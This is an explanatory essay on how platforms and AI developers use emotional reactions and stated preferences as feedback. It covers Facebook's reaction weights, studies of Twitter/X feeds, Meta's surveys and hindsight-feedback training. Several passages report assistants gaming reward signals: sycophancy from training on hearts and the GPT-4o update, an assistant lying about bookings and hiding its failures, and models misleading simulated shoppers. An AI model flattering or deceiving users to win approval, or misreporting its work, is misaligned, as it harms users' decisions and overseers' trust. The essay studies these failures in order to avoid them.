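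The paper compares eight objectives, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious is one of the paper's own proposals, which allows the assistant to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. The two versions of Bob disagree so completely that this objective requires the assistant to do nothing.

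## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by emotional reactions?

In February 2016, Facebook added love, haha, wow, sad and angry reactions to the "like", the largest known case of a company going from one approval button to several emotional ones. Facebook had 1.6 billion users at the time, according to Reuters' *Facebook Won't Use New Emoticons to Target Users* (2016).

Facebook used the clicks to rank posts in its News Feed, the personalised list people see when they open the site. It calculates a score for every post a user might see and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Publishers and politicians notice which posts do well and write more like them. Giving a reaction a high weight in the score can therefore change what people write, much as a reward changes what an assistant writes.

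### Five likes for any feeling

At first, Facebook counted every reaction as a like. Krug (2016), in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*, explained that the company would take any reaction as a sign that the user wanted more posts of that type, and hoped to learn over time how to weight the reactions differently. The Independent pointed out at the launch that people who clicked "angry" to show they didn't want to see something would get more of it.

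In 2017, TNW's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️'s above your ?'s* reported Facebook's statement that reactions now counted slightly more than likes, and that all reactions had equal weight. The company considered a reaction a stronger sign of interest because choosing one took an extra step. But *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on leaked internal documents, revealed that each reaction actually counted as five likes starting in 2017.

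The reasoning about effort has some support. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where staff from several platforms agreed that actions requiring more effort, such as a reaction instead of a like, tend to be more valuable for keeping users. Meta chose hearts for its assistant partly for the same reason. But a signal can predict whether people return without showing whether a post was good for them.

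Facebook also had a commercial problem, as comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The company responded with a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", built in just over a month and introduced in January 2018. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes how staff chose the points for each type of interaction. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post as a result.

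On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a comment of roughly five or more different words 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. An angry reaction from a stranger was therefore worth 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for a like before multiplication.

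### What the staff found

According to Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked early on, "to play devil's advocate", whether the fivefold weight would favor controversial posts over agreeable ones. An employee also warned that it might lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

In a public comment, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, encouraged a user to click "angry" on posts they disliked, but the ranking treated those clicks as a reason to show more posts like them.

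In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emotional reaction from five likes to four. The following year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Wow and haha were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation, while love and sad seemed safer.

A developer could easily have made the mistake of rewarding pleasant reactions and penalising unpleasant ones, which would have boosted haha instead of sad. People laugh at their opponents as well as at jokes. Metz cites an internal note explaining that people in Myanmar took a haha on a serious post as an insult.

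In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to count several reactions as one like each, or not at all. A later version kept love and sad at four likes each. One employee called this an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments. But it required senior managers to accept "different values for different reaction types", and at the last minute the company decided not to extend the change worldwide. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

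Some employees argued for that caution, pointing out that anger is a "core human emotion" and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A ranking that discounts anger could bury a true report of police violence along with a false rumour. But weighting all reactions equally also favoured some posts over others, and by then Facebook had evidence of which posts benefited.

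Staff later suggested lowering the weight of anger again, and one proposed removing the button, but the weights stayed the same. In April 2019, Facebook introduced another tool, for demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus found no record of how the company used it or whether it worked. Facebook set no upper limit on scores, which seriously weakened demotion in general. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving a score that high left the post at the top of the feed.

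Facebook cut the weights in 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. It first reduced all reactions to 1.5 likes, then in September set angry to zero and raised love and sad to two. Facebook also considered public relations in choosing zero. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal whose writers had asked the communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

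### Three posts under five sets of weights

An invented example shows how these changes could affect a ranking. A neighbour's photos of a rebuilt playground get 300 likes and 50 loves. A false rumour that the council is selling the library gets 120 likes and 150 angry reactions. A birth announcement gets 120 likes and 150 loves. The table adds up each post's points, counting only likes and reactions.

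| Weights in force | Love | Angry | Playground | Rumour | Birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2016 | 1 | 1 | 350 | 270 | 270 |
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 550 | 870 | 870 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 500 | 720 | 720 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 375 | 345 | 345 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 400 | 120 | 420 |

The rumour ranks below the playground at first, moves above it in 2017 and drops below it again in 2020. When all reactions have the same weight, the rumour ranks above the playground if that weight is more than 1.8. Lowering the weight puts the playground back above the rumour, but it also pushes the birth announcement down. The rumour and the birth announcement have identical scores until September 2020.

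Facebook's actual calculation was more complicated. Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms typically add up predictions of what each user will do, often with hundreds of other terms. If Facebook estimated a 2% chance that a user would click "angry", a weight of 5 would add 0.1 points to the post's score for that user. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked document that describes using "p(anger)", apparently this kind of prediction, to reduce the impact of angry reactions.

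### After anger stopped counting

After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". Users' activity on Facebook didn't change, according to one of the documents. Managers had worried for years about losing engagement, but on this evidence they could have removed the weight much earlier without losing much.

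The small share of angry clicks helps explain why activity held up. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At 1.5 points each, the angry clicks supplied about 0.6 billion points, or 0.8% of the total from those three buttons. Removing them would barely change most posts' scores, but it could matter a lot for the few posts that drew most of the anger, many of which the 2019 research had found were bad.

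It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the improvements were. Facebook also raised the weights of love and sad at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes, so those changes could have contributed too. The angry reaction's weight had already fallen from 5 to 1.5 before it was cut to zero, so the finding doesn't measure the effect of the original weight.

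Reactions didn't carry the most weight either. Twenty arguments in the comments under the library rumour would have added 600 points at the 2018 weight, compared with 750 for its 150 angry clicks at five points each. Facebook's researchers put much of the blame on reshares, which often carried misinformation and violent content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 overhaul, which included more than the reaction weights, had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties have a motive to blame the platform for their own attacks, but Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

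These signals also overlap. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which articles with more angry, sad, love or wow reactions also had more reshares. The association was strongest for anger, where an increase of two standard deviations in angry reactions went with 21% more reshares. An article that angered readers could therefore gain points from both the angry reactions and the reshares. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts.

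### Did Facebook single out anger?

Much of the press coverage gave the impression that Facebook had given extra weight to anger alone. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* named only anger in its headline, and Fortune (2021) summed up the story as "Five is greater than one." Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that love, haha, wow and sad had the same weight as anger. The Washington Post article mentioned this, but its headline and opening paragraphs concentrated on anger, and Techdirt's writer missed the mention on a first reading. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, added that users clicked "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on what spread.

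The critics are right that Facebook didn't choose to promote anger over affection. However, Techdirt wrongly describes the 2018 cut as applying only to anger. Merrill and Oremus state that Facebook kept the reaction weights equal, and Metz confirms that they were still equal in December 2019. Cato's comparison of totals is also correct, but a ranking depends on differences between posts, so billions of loves on family photos didn't stop angry reactions from raising a rumour's rank.

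Oremus responded to the criticism by saying that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions, made by people for business reasons, become the status quo. Techdirt thought this was unfair because Facebook did eventually change the weights. But the change took about three years, and the company had evidence of the problem for at least the last year.

In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff who worked on harmful content explained that many of the documents are posts and comment threads by employees who had no part in the decision. Because the names were removed, readers can't tell whether the early warning came from a senior engineer or an employee who wasn't involved. That weakens the claim that Facebook's leaders knew of the risk in advance. It matters less for the weights. Several news organisations found them in the documents,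 and a spokesperson confirmed that the weight for anger was still zero in 2021.

As the critics pointed out, Facebook gave five different emotional reactions the same weight, each counting as a stronger like, rather than deliberately favouring anger. This correction makes the case more useful to anyone designing feedback for an assistant, because simply avoiding a deliberate preference for anger would not have prevented the problem. In psychologists' terms, the formula kept something close to arousal (how strong a feeling is) and discarded valence (whether it is pleasant or unpleasant). Combining the reactions this way may have looked neutral, but it treated fury at a rumour as just as good a reason to show a post as joy at a birth.

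Having separate buttons still helped. Facebook had stored the reactions separately even while it scored them identically, so its data scientists could later check which ones were associated with misinformation and change one weight without changing the others. With only a like button, some of the 150 people angered by the library rumour might have clicked it and others might have done nothing, and the data scientists would have learned little from either response.

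## Do people value the posts they react to?

Facebook couldn't tell from click counts whether users valued the posts they reacted to. A user might click "angry" under a report of police violence and be glad to have read it, or spend ten minutes arguing under a false rumour and wish they had never seen it. To find out which posts users value, researchers have to ask them which posts they want and compare the answers with what the ranking algorithm shows them.

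### Twitter's feed and its users' answers

Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement (behaviour that platforms treat as a sign of interest), such as reposting, replying or spending at least two minutes on a post.

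The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected and hid the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each post, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how much they felt each emotion themselves. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

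The chronological posts serve as a comparison because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows many furious commentators, an angry feed may be what they asked for. Comparing two feeds for the same person largely controls for that choice.

The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
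| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random post chosen by the algorithm would seem angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Users would want the algorithm's post more only about 52% of the time, and about 45% of the time for political posts. So users were close to indifferent overall, and any gain came from non-political posts. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

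Authors' sadness and anxiety also rose, by 0.22 and 0.23. Readers felt more of all four emotions, with sadness up by 0.09 and anxiety and happiness up by 0.12 each. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back, and good feelings ought to do that. The rise in all four emotions resembles the effect of Facebook weighting every reaction equally, though Twitter had no button for anger.

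The political posts that Twitter's algorithm chose were also more hostile to the other side, and readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them. But the algorithm also showed posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and some of the users' dislike of the political posts may simply be because people care less for strangers' politics, even when it's polite.

### A feed of posts people said they wanted

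Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, or what people say they want when asked. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 posts as 1 if the person wanted posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want them. The simulated feed kept the ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random.

Posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the posts Twitter selected, and readers reported the same differences in their own feelings. Part of that improvement was built into the method, because people rated their feelings and their wish for similar posts in the same survey. If they said "no" to more posts like the ones that annoyed them, ranking by that answer was bound to improve the feelings they reported.

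The simulated feed was also less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers also found no significant change in how readers felt about either side.

This result is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will be fairer when asked to reflect. Milli and colleagues contrast it with earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who looked at groups defined by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Political loyalty may be more deliberate than favoring one's own race or religion, in which case a survey question wouldn't remove it.

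With only three possible scores, many posts in the simulation tie, so the tie-breaking rule determines much of the feed. When the researchers broke ties against posts hostile to the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more posts from their own side. A real platform could do better still, because it has far more than 20 posts to choose from. Civil posts from opponents may have been scarce in this pool, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

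### Likes, reposts and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's feed with people's broader values. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, then measured which of these posts X was more likely to promote to the person's "For You" feed.

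People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between how much a person cared about each value and how often it appeared in those accounts' posts was 0.30. But the correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15, so it tended slightly towards posts expressing values people cared less about. It favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition over posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

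These correlations are weak, and what people value in life isn't necessarily what they want to read. Someone who cares about nature may use X to follow football. Milli and colleagues tested more directly whether people want the posts they are shown, by asking them about each post.

The more useful result for anyone designing feedback is how each kind of engagement lined up with people's values.

| What the user did | Democrats | Republicans |
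|---|---|---|
| Liked a post | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted it | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to it | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People tend to like and repost what fits their values. Replies are the exception, so Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much toward a post's score as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which Democrats reply to posts to argue with them, and the algorithm treats those replies as interest and shows them more posts to argue with.

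They didn't test whether the loop causes the mismatch, and their data on users' own behaviour were limited to 961 labelled actions from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported the idea. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he called the prediction of replies the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He said that X had recently multiplied the weight given to predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X could reduce ragebait without ignoring replies, by distinguishing friendly exchanges from arguments with strangers.

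Another option is to let people choose the values themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave users controls for how much weight their feed gave each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", a problem much like the missing opponents in the simulated Twitter feed.

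### Changing what people see

Asking people about posts one at a time doesn't show how a feed affects them over days or weeks. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed X users' feeds for a week during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent the posts in each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising.

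The study had 1,256 participants in two experiments. In one, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 such posts a day. Each experiment had a comparison group with an unaltered feed. In short surveys placed among the posts, participants rated how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

With fewer polarising posts, anger was 5.1 points and sadness 3.7 points lower than in the comparison group. With more of them, anger was 5.1 points and sadness 4.4 points higher. Calm and excitement didn't change. Feelings towards the other party, measured after the experiment on another 100-point scale, warmed by 2.1 points in the first experiment and cooled by 2.5 in the second. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

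The emotional effects no longer appeared in the final survey. They may have been brief, as the researchers think, but people rated how often they had felt each emotion over the past week on a five-point scale, which could easily miss a difference of 5 points in 100.

Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, but this is only weak evidence that a platform could make its feed calmer without losing engagement. People with extra polarising posts reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in the comparison group, and people with fewer reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those differences could be chance, but even a doubling of the reshare rate wasn't significant, so the study can't rule out an effect that a platform would care about.

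Researchers disagree about whether feeds have lasting effects on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

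Switching the ranking algorithm off had no detectable effect on people's politics, as on Facebook. Switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration. The ranked feed also led some of them to follow conservative activists. People keep following these accounts after they leave the ranked feed, which helps explain why switching the algorithm off has so little effect.

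Neither switch changed people's wellbeing, party loyalties or hostility to the other party. The finding on hostility doesn't contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who pushed polarising posts so far down the feed that people rarely saw them, whereas a chronological feed still shows whatever the people you follow are angry about. Gauthier and colleagues' result complicates the idea of a stated preference, because a feed that changes whom people follow may also change what they later say they want.

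### What platforms gained by asking

Platforms have surveyed users about individual posts for years. In an industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up in 2024, 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many companies train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions to rank posts. They also agreed that ranking this way can bring users back more often.

In January 2026 Meta described such a system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. It asks randomly chosen users one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Thousands of people answer each day, but they are a tiny share of all viewers, so Meta trains a small model to predict everyone else's answers. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions about behaviour such as likes and viewing time, so it can learn which combinations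 of behaviour actually go with satisfaction.

Meta had previously guessed people's interests with rules based on their behaviour. When those rules flagged a video as a good match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, and it also found 66.1% of the videos that users called a good match, up from 45.4%. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one. In a test on more than 10 million Reels users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in engagement is more surprising than the better ratings, because a system trained on survey answers should improve survey answers.

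In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for "more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, along with separate samples for the question about interests and for "Was this video worth your time?" They tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

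| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| The same, plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking whether people valued what they saw, but it added nothing to the prediction of return visits. The question about returning did best, which is unsurprising because returning was the outcome being predicted. But someone can honestly answer "very likely" about videos they wish they watched less. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts return visits may end up measuring engagement again, this time through a stated preference.

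To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance $p$ that a user would say they were likely to return, and adjusted each video's score as follows:

$$\text{final score} = \text{base score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the boost and the penalty. The boost is the same for every video above the threshold, so a video with a $p$ of 0.99 gets the same boost as one with a $p$ of 0.77. Uncertain cases keep their original score.

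In a 14-day test, reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, or 3 extra visits in every 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large. That may still matter to a company with billions of users, but the effect on each user is very small. The subtitle of Bakhshi and colleagues' 2026 paper refers to "long-term user value", but the abstract refers more modestly to "short-horizon retention".

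### From feeds to assistants

The finding about replies on X should also apply to assistants, even though a feed ranks existing posts and an assistant writes each reply for one person. The finding concerns why people write back, and people often write back to an assistant because its last answer was wrong. If the assistant gets the cheese-seller's shipping costs wrong, the seller may send four more messages to sort it out, and a developer who rewarded long conversations would be rewarding the mistake. Hearts and thumbs up are closer to likes, which did fit people's values on X, so they are probably a better guide than message counts.

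The contrast between political posts and the rest of the Twitter feed also shows that an overall average can hide differences between subjects. For example, people might be slightly more pleased with an updated assistant overall because it writes better recipes and emails, even though they value its advice on family quarrels less. A developer would need to break the ratings down by subject to see this.

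A developer could easily copy Meta's method for Reels by surveying users about a small sample of replies and training a reward model to predict the answers for the rest. But mistakes in the predictions would do more damage when training an assistant. When Meta's model flags a Reel as a good match, it's wrong about 37% of the time, and the mistake gives a modest boost to a video that already exists. An assistant in training can learn to produce the kind of reply that the reward model overrates, as the assistant Meta trained on heart reactions did with its goodbyes.

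Stated preferences could also work out worse for assistants than for feeds. The simulated Twitter feed left out posts from people who disagreed with the reader, which is the closest a feed can come to sycophancy. Its pool of 20 posts limited how agreeable it could get, but an assistant can write a new agreeable reply every time. If someone asked the excited cheese-seller "Do you want more replies like this?" after the reply that praised the plan, the seller would sincerely say yes. On Facebook, a stranger might comment to ask about shipping, but in a private chat nobody else is there to ask.

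The results on anger probably transfer least to AI assistants. Much of the anger on Twitter was about politics and aimed at third parties, and people will argue with a stranger's post for a long time. People who are angry at their assistant are more likely to give it a thumbs down or leave. So far, training on reactions has made assistants more cheerful and flattering, as happened with Meta's use of heart reactions and the GPT-4o update. Companion apps may be an exception, because their pushier farewell messages made people angry but still got them to write back.

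The Twitter audit also couldn't measure how writers adapt. If outrage ranks well, people post more of it, and eventually the chronological feed contains more of it too. This is less of a problem for assistants, because a developer can give the same prompts to the model before and after training and compare the replies. The effect on users is harder to measure. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that if developers took a flattering assistant away from long-time users and found their opinions unchanged, they would learn little about how it had affected those users. Its effects may last after it is gone. The cheese-seller, for example, may already have signed a year's lease on a warehouse. Developers would learn more by giving the assistant to people who had never used it and comparing them with similar people who still hadn't.

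## How can a developer learn from emotional reactions without maximising them?

A developer can record users' delight, annoyance and trust without making them training targets. The developer can also use these reactions to find bad replies, choose between finished models, or set a limit on one kind of harm. These uses differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard they push the assistant towards whatever raises the measure. Flaws in the measure matter more when that pressure is stronger.

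### Reading reactions to find failures

The gentlest way to use an annoyed message is to review the reply before it. In *WildFeedback*, Shi and colleagues found 27,711 messages expressing dissatisfaction and 8,186 expressing satisfaction in ChatGPT conversations, so there are plenty of complaints to read. But GPT-4 labelled the messages, and it agreed with human experts less closely on dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50) than on satisfaction (0.69), so reviewers should expect false alarms.

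Someone who reads the whole conversation can see that the tenant is angry with the landlord and that the assistant described the lease correctly. But reviewing only complaints misses failures that please people. The cheese-seller who wrote "This made my day!" would not appear among the complaints, so reviewers should also read some of the happiest conversations. Staff can also game the measure. If a team's target is fewer complaints, the easiest way to meet it may be to make the assistant more agreeable.

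*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) automates part of this work, using the content of a complaint rather than how upset the user sounds. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", gets something else and writes "I said YES or NO only." The researchers add the complaint to the model's input and recalculate the probability of each word in the original reply. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the failure, so training discourages them. This makes sense when the complaint is fair, but if the seller writes "Why are you so negative?", it might discourage the words that named the flaw.

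### Choosing between finished models

A developer can also compare candidate models by the reactions they get. Han and colleagues suggest using Meta's heart score to block releases that would get fewer hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If the developer never trains the candidates on the score, they can't learn tricks to raise it.

Choosing by a score is still optimisation. Suppose a release score is the sum of usefulness and charm, which are unrelated and vary equally among ten candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's total score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and its usefulness and charm will each be about 1.09 standard deviations above their own means. The choice raises charm as much as usefulness, even though nobody trained for charm. If each new set of candidates starts from the previous winner, the effect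 builds up.

A veto selects for high scores much less strongly. If the developer rejects only the lowest scorer of ten models and chooses among the other nine on unrelated grounds, the expected score rises by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if they pick the highest scorer. A veto still protects users from a model they clearly dislike, but it wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update, which users seemed to like.

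### Limiting one kind of harm

A developer can make stronger use of reactions by penalising bad ones during training, but only beyond a limit. In the earlier example of weighted sums, the honest reply A scored 0.5 for annoyance and the flattering reply B scored 0.05. With a limit of 0.6, neither reply loses points, so B gains nothing from being more soothing. With a limit of 0.4, only A loses points, so training pushes the assistant away from the honest reply. The limit therefore has to be high enough to allow justified annoyance.

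An assistant like the one that lied about bookings can stay within such a limit by hiding its failures, so the developer also needs to check whether its claims are true.

### Rewarding the reaction itself

Rewarding a reaction directly puts the most pressure on the model to produce it. A good argument for doing so is that users' feelings are evidence annotators can't supply. An annotator can judge whether a reply to a widow is accurate and sounds kind, but only the widow knows whether it comforted her. A reward model can also score millions of conversations, more than reviewers can read.

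The objection is that such a reward also favours manipulation. A false promise that the widow can keep her house might comfort her faster than an accurate answer.

The first argument strongly supports collecting reactions but gives less support for maximising them, because a developer can learn that the widow felt hurt without using her comfort as a reward. Rewarding emotional reactions directly makes most sense when the reply is mainly meant to produce a feeling and a mistake would do little harm, as with a joke or a bedtime story. For business or medical advice, the improvement in tone seems too small to justify the risk unless another reward firmly protects accuracy.

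### Waiting for the consequences

Developers can also change when they ask for feedback. A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant's reply influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested feedback that people give after learning the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the outcome so that nobody has to wait for it.

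Let $s$ be the true situation, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and let $U(s)$ be how well things turn out for the user. In simplified notation, immediate and hindsight feedback estimate

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after reading the reply, and $P$ is a prediction made without seeing the assistant's claims. An assistant can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic. It can't change $P$, so it can raise the second only by helping the user make a better decision. The prediction can therefore contain errors without giving the assistant a reason to lie.

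In the main experiment, a simulated customer with a particular requirement chose among three products. The assistant could see each product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, either straight after the purchase decision or after learning whether the product met the requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable purchase scored −1.

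Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 such comparisons. With immediate feedback, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average outcome was −0.71. Since only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the outcome was 0.18. The outcome was still 0.12 when the researchers used the small assistant model itself to simulate the consequences.

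They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 people each. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
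| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05, well within the margin of error, so they couldn't be used to tell the two assistants apart. The second ratings differed by more than a full point.

This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but shopping is an easy case. The purchases were imaginary, the requirements were clear, and a language model supplied all the training feedback. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so they would not know to criticise an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of a good product. Similarly, a seller who drops a sound business plan may never find out that it would have worked. Feedback given in hindsight also can't help if the assistant has changed what the person values, as in the example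 of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

### Which reply deserves the credit?

Developers could instead collect real outcomes by asking the cheese-seller a month later about profits and regret. By then, the seller may have received 40 replies from the assistant and advice from friends, and the price of milk may have changed.

A common training method scores several attempts at the same task and gives every reply in attempt $k$ the credit

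$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_k$ is the final outcome, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation across the attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, every reply in it gets about +1.73, and every reply in the failed attempts gets about −0.58. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, a mistake and its later repair all receive equal credit this way. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from.

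*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit more finely for emotional support. A language model tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs met, and each reply is scored by how much it reduces that distance. If the distance goes from 10 to 7, then 8, then 3, the replies score 3, −1 and 5. Training also uses the total from each reply onwards, which is 7, 4 and 5 if later progress counts in full. The middle reply, perhaps an uncomfortable question, therefore gets some credit for the progress that followed.

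On a test using the same kind of simulated conversations, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 for training on the final outcome. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the score rose only from 74.0 to 75.7. The method also needs a measurement after every reply, which a developer wouldn't have for the month after the chat.

Real outcomes are more useful for comparing whole versions of an assistant than for judging individual replies. Suppose a new version raises the share of small businesses that survive their first year from 50% to 52%. A developer would need about 10,000 owners per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A large company could run a test of that size to compare two versions, but couldn't repeat it for every reply.

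The developer would also have to assign the versions at random. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned types of chatbot use had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

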